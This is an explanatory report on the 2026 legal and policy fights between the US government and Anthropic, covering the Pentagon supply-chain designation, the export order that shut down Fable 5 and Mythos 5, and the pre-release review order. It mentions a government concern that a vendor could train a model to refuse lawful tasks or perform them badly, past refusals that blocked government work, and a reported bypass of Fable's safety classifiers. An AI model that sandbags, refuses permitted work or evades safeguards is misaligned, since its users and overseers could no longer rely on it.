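Over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the defence department and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a firm that sold boots to the Army from using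 Claude to answer its customers' emails.

Afterwards, on Monday 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk while still negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with the President's post. The Treasury, the State Department, and the agency that oversees housing finance stopped using Anthropic's products. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them.

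Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, may review decisions under the second. On 26 March Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first statute. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the second. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets its AI during a war. Defence contractors therefore still could not use Claude on the department's contracts, MeriTalk reported, while other agencies could keep buying it.

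### The government's case

The government argues that unelected executives should not add their own rules, even well-meant ones, on how the armed forces use AI. Voters choose the President, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and officers answer to both. An "all lawful uses" clause permits nothing that those laws forbid, and Americans who want tighter limits on autonomous weapons can ask Congress for them.

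Officials also feared that the restrictions would leave commanders waiting for a software supplier's answer in the middle of an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company, in real time, to seek an exception to a red line. He also reported that an Anthropic executive, speaking with another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

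The government's technical argument was that nobody can fully inspect a model. Engineers can test how a model behaves, but they can't read its weights to predict what it will do in untested situations. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a set of principles and periodically replaces its models. A company that thinks some lawful missions are wrong could train the next version to refuse them or perform them badly. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that Claude might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This was probably the government's best point. Even Lawfare, whose early analysis found serious legal problems with the designation, accepted that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

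### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it knew Claude's weaknesses better than the Pentagon did. Its testing had convinced the company that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where one mistake could kill people. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits were based on how the models behave and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. This argument resembles a manufacturer's warning about what a machine can safely do. It supports a warning better than a permanent ban, because the military can run its own tests and models improve.

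The surveillance restriction rested more on gaps in the law. A promise to obey the law protects people only as far as the law does, and Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can already buy some personal records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never study such records for the whole population, but a model might combine them into profiles of millions of people, and each step could be legal. Congress had not yet considered this question, which is a good answer to the claim that Congress should decide it, but that still leaves a private company to decide what should happen in the meantime.

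The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence on sabotage. Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down, and cannot see what users ask it. Each new model replaces the old one only after the department has tested and approved it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Before the designation, he had also told officials that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

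Anthropic argued that the government went further than ending the contract because officials wanted to punish the company for speaking in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". Retired military officers, 149 former judges and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

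### Two laws on supply chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when senators worried that foreign-made components could carry malicious code into military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require a written finding that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

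| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use more widely |
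| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency head may delay if the need is urgent |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review such decisions |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

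Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the 2010 law, which concerns hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its position openly and argued for it over months of polite emails. The department argued that a company so stubborn might turn to secret sabotage, but Lin found no evidence for that inference. If officials could designate any supplier they found too difficult to trust, she reasoned, the limits Congress wrote into the law would mean nothing.

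She also found that officials had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in his letters. Department rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

The government's explanation also kept changing. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from future versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that live access was not the department's "true concern". They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

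On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence of this in what officials had written, including Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin held that it had not proved this. She was plainly troubled that the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

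Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, citing the Ralls decision on the Chinese-owned wind farms in Oregon. Officials would then have learned that they had misunderstood how Anthropic supplies its models. Anthropic lost one main claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, because its lawyers had barely argued it.

Part of Lin's order relies on contradictions in the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. This contradiction is weaker than Lin suggests, since officials could consistently believe that Claude was very valuable without restrictions and risky with them. It is harder to explain why they would work closely with a company they believed might sabotage its own software. In April, Anthropic offered agencies its new Mythos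 model for defensive cyber work, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

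The majority decided that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. Burke Kappler describes its reading in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use can mean to decline to allow it. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could therefore pose a supply chain risk even if it is open and sincere about its reasons.

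The evidence of earlier refusals looks weaker in Lin's account. In its California briefs, the government relied on a 2025 case at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Staff there were using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's training can surprise a government user, but it proves little about the models on military systems.

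The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract and tried to expand the relationship. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down. The majority thought Hegseth's post, despite its "flourishes", was about a contract term.

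The majority also found the procedure fair, because the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and then let it contest them. The department reconsidered and reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the same list of verbs and the law's history that the statute was aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce terms the department finds unreasonable would be certain to "manipulate" its product. Because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not reach the First Amendment question.

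Henderson's objection is serious because nearly all commercial software comes with terms that restrict its use. The law still requires officials to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But if judges defer to the department on those findings too, a supplier has few grounds left to challenge an exclusion.

The wording of the two statutes explains much of the split, since "any person" covers more people than "an adversary", but it doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about speech. Both courts considered the same few days in February. Amodei refused the contract term and criticized it in the same public statement, so the timing doesn't show which of the two the government was reacting to. The scope of the government's response is better evidence of its motive, because a ban on selling Claude to a housing agency does nothing to protect a military network.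 Lin was reviewing that wider ban, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions, and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required.

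Some commentators think Anthropic's petition has a good chance. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not ruled on the petition by then, so Anthropic remained excluded from defence work.

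### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems shortly before the February meeting, and it announced no restrictions like Anthropic's.

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement still prohibited using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The wording it published on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety systems and keep its models on cloud servers. In early March, after criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

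Google reportedly agreed that spring to let its models be used on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

As written, OpenAI's and Google's limits cover much the same uses as Anthropic's. They differ mainly in who makes the final decision. Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that would hold whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI's weapons clause depends on existing law and policy, and the department can rewrite its own policies. In an internal memorandum that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, and a company that runs its own safety software on its own servers may have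 more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But if that software ever conflicts with a lawful order, the department will have the same complaint about an "operational veto" that it made against Anthropic.

### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

When the Pentagon could not get Claude on its own terms, it turned to companies that offered terms it preferred. Nobody in the litigation disputed its right to do so. Even Lin's first order, in March, left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to other AI providers, provided it followed the ordinary rules.

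The government went beyond that choice. It barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department and told civilian agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth also forbade military suppliers to do any business with Anthropic.

The security argument is strongest for the bar on contractors. Other companies build Claude into products they sell to the military, so cancelling Anthropic's contract would not remove Claude from military systems. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already cover risky subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why those rules would have been insufficient. The D.C. Circuit let the bar stand. The government-wide ban is much harder to defend on security grounds, because many of the agencies it covers do no defence or intelligence work. By the end, nobody defended the ban on all commercial dealings, including the government's lawyers.

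If a department can only choose its suppliers, a developer that dislikes its terms can sell to someone else. If it can also damage the developer's other business, the department's requests come closer to orders, which gives it more control over AI. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

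## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

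Until then, American developers had decided for themselves when to withdraw a model, but this time the President and the Commerce Secretary made the decision. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The official reason was that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. This is a traditional national security concern, but officials applied it to a product already on sale to the general public.

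### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had let only a handful of organizations use a model this capable.

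Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said government officials had helped test Fable and had approved its release. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had also warned the company that the launch would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier.

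On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told the administration that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe.

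Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei, at President Trump's direction, to say that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. After realizing that the letter meant taking the models offline, Amodei called back that night. Lutnick confirmed that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

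### How an export rule reached American users

The order didn't mention Americans. It affected them through a chain of five steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which put the Commerce Department in charge of dual-use exports, also allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
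2. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick cited a section on items that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
3. New controls usually take the form of a public rule, often after a period for comments. An is-informed letter avoids this. It is a private notice telling one company that a specific export now needs a licence, and it takes effect at once. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.
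4. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign national here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a Canadian engineer works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, showing her the technology counts as sending it to Canada.
5. Americans still needed no licence, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests also came from other companies' software, with no sign of who was behind them. Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, so the only safe way to comply was to cut off everyone.

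The order also affected Anthropic's internal use of the models, since its foreign employees needed a licence too. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought such a rule risked shutting out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He nevertheless found the order's legal basis "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which he did not say of the Pentagon's designation.

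### Whether using a model is an export

The legal doubts are mostly about the word "release". Someone who copies a model's weights has clearly received the technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department's own rules weaken its case. In 2016 the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which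 would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

The department could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it can hardly claim that remote users take nothing away. The department could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This second argument seems stronger, but it fits the letter badly because Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not any category of answer. It would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and that was the point in dispute.

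The order was also much broader than its stated reason, since the section Lutnick cited concerns a short list of countries and the ban applied to the whole world. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the Biden administration, complained to the podcast host Jordan Schneider that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them go to China (*Emergency Pod*, Schneider, 2026). He also recalled that Biden officials generally exempted emerging technology from the deemed export rule because of the rule's effect on American business.

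Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A week later the department withdrew the controls itself. Anthropic complied with the order, called the affair a misunderstanding and negotiated, but did not publicly challenge the order on legal grounds.

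### The dispute over the danger

Officials described the weakness as grave. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official accused the company of "recklessness". Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government also acted because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a reason it did not give in public.

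The best argument for the order is that a few days offline would cost Anthropic money, whereas nobody could undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Anthropic had itself warned that models of this class were dangerous in the wrong hands. Officials who had just heard from six companies could reasonably want the model off the market while they investigated. They also told Axios that they wanted time to strengthen the government's defences before any model this capable became widely available.

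Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, which they argued could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

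Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the bypass was. It named the models it had compared, and outsiders could repeat the tests, while the government published nothing. But the comparison is not evidence about the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, which had nothing to do with Fable's safeguards.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved on the Friday. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first position was "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic said it never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic believed there was little to fix.

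Some critics suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute, and Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating it. A White House official said the two matters were unrelated. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This suggests officials were worried about more than one company, though they never imposed export controls on OpenAI.

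### Objections to the method

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay proposing such a power, with independent assessment and protection against political favouritism. The company objected that it had instead received a secret letter, with no stated standard and no written evidence.

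Others said much the same more bluntly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the order "the worst version" of a licensing system because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick whether other developers should expect the same treatment. An article in War on the Rocks proposed a review agency created by statute, with emergency powers designed for AI.

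R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected instead that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint. That objection applies better to encryption software than to a hosted model like Fable, which Anthropic took offline in under five hours.

McGuire had some sympathy for the officials. He thought they had recognized a real problem and that writing good rules for it was very hard, but he blamed them for starting so late that they had to improvise.

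### An economic ministry and its security advisers

The Commerce Department, an economic ministry, issued the order without the formal agreement of the core national security agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is also part of Commerce.

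Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns first to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had already been warning the White House about what Mythos might do to the financial system. Axios reported that the decision then went through Lutnick and Trump, and its account did not mention a request from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

Once the models were offline, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour with government specialists. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to do more. The National Cyber Director and the White House science office also joined the technical talks. Formally the NSA only gave advice, but the models stayed offline until it and the other agencies were satisfied.

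Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also more often blocks harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign staff, but kept the controls on Fable. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, until he withdrew all the controls on 30 June, the Commerce Secretary was choosing a private company's customers by name. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos.

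### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three undertakings, which techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* lists. Anthropic would look for and address security risks in the two models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The company published a longer set of commitments the same day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

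- to give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
- to investigate significant bypasses and misuse quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards for testing;
- to set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests; and
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

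As written, these commitments give officials a right to be informed and consulted, but Anthropic did not promise to wait for permission before a release. Some of the commitments build on testing that Anthropic had already done with the government for nearly two years.

The commitments are worth more to the government because it can threaten to bring back the licence requirement. In the same letter, Lutnick reserved the right to do so if circumstances changed or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* calls this a "conditional reprieve". It is easy to accuse a company of breaking a duty to work diligently on protocols that nobody has yet written. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported Lutnick's public statement that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and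 approve Fable 5". No law required his approval. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

In practice this comes close to a veto over Anthropic's later releases. It is less secure than a statutory veto, because a court might hold that remote access is not an export. But a company that went to court could lose weeks of sales before a ruling, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. None of the published commitments gives officials a say over training or internal use.

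## The US framework for reviewing models before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on how the government would examine such models. The order invites developers to show officials their most capable models early. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any intention to license AI. On paper, developers still decide when to release a model and who can use it first, as they always have, but by July officials were influencing both decisions. The order interprets national security fairly narrowly, since its tests cover only a model's cyber capabilities.

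### How Mythos changed the policy

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to test their models for safety and report on those with possible military uses. His administration also cut funding and staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks.

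In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic withheld the model from public release and gave a preview to about 150 participants in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. White House officials began briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a review. Sources at the companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

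CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and MeriTalk reported that it had renegotiated the older agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.

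### The cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order in the Oval Office the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't like certain aspects of the order.

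Others around Trump wanted the order, or something stronger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favoured signing it. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had asked the president to make testing mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but admitted it had drawbacks. A company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, and officials who helped choose the first users could favour some firms over others. They thought the danger of cyberattacks justified accepting these drawbacks. They warned that without a settled procedure, the White House would improvise and overreach in a crisis. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, seventeen days later, looks much like what they feared. Trump had signed the order by then, so a written procedure existed but did not prevent the letter.

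The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had also pushed for the clause against licensing, while some officials wanted the review to be compulsory. That clause was already in the leaked May draft, so Sacks's call seems mainly to have achieved the shorter window.

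### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design the system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The White House text does not name CAISI.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never see its own result.
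2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the defence department, but none of them has a veto. The Commerce Department is not among those he must consult at this step.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
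4. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when the first outside companies get the model, which may be well before the public does.
5. The developer and the government "collaborate" to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies.
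6. Nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licence or other permission for developing or releasing a model.

The last clause only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a licensing law. It doesn't stop them from using another law to the same effect, and section 5 of the order preserves all the powers that agencies already have. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic without breaking the order's terms, even if doing so went against its spirit.

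The first two steps are not voluntary either. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a company that declines the programme still can't refuse the label, which comes from a test it can't see or contest.

Suppose Norwell, the fictional company from the earlier example, has built a new model called Heron. It plans to release Heron to selected partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. In August it asks whether the framework covers Heron. The NSA runs its benchmark and answers yes, without saying how far Heron is above the threshold. Government testers get access on 1 September and discover that Heron can break into a type of controller that many waterworks use. Norwell adds a safeguard and agrees with the government on sixty first users, including the controller's manufacturer. They get Heron on 1 October and have a month to repair their systems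 before the public release.

Norwell could also refuse to take part and sell Heron to everyone on 1 September. The order sets no penalty for refusing, but Norwell's lawyers would have to guess whether it made a letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic more likely. If a company does take part, the testers might find something alarming on the twenty-ninth day, and the order doesn't say what finding would justify a longer delay or who would decide.

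### Choosing the first users

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early trial of the new approach, before the framework existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Altman told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it had limited the release at the government's request, Fortune (2026) reported. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

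On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public launch followed two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". This was probably right as a matter of law, but it was an incomplete account of the previous two weeks, because OpenAI had wanted a general launch and held it back when officials asked.

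According to mid-July reports, Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners in their cyber defence programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak (CNBC, cited in Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026) describes the mechanism as a new clearinghouse programme called Gold Eagle, which would decide which partners get access to new models. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

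CNBC's sources were anonymous, but their account fits the public record. Lutnick had already approved a list of organizations for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI had confirmed sharing its own list. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury only to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and gives it no authority over who may use a model. If Gold Eagle grew out of that clearinghouse, officials turned a service for defenders into a way to choose companies' customers, without changing the order.

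These lists matter commercially as well as for security. A bank on a list can find and fix its weaknesses weeks before a rival can, and a software company can start building products on the new model.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented it to a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms among the attendees. Nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the document, so even the companies most familiar with the rules rely partly on memory. Fortune (2026) reported that attendees agreed to the arrangement.

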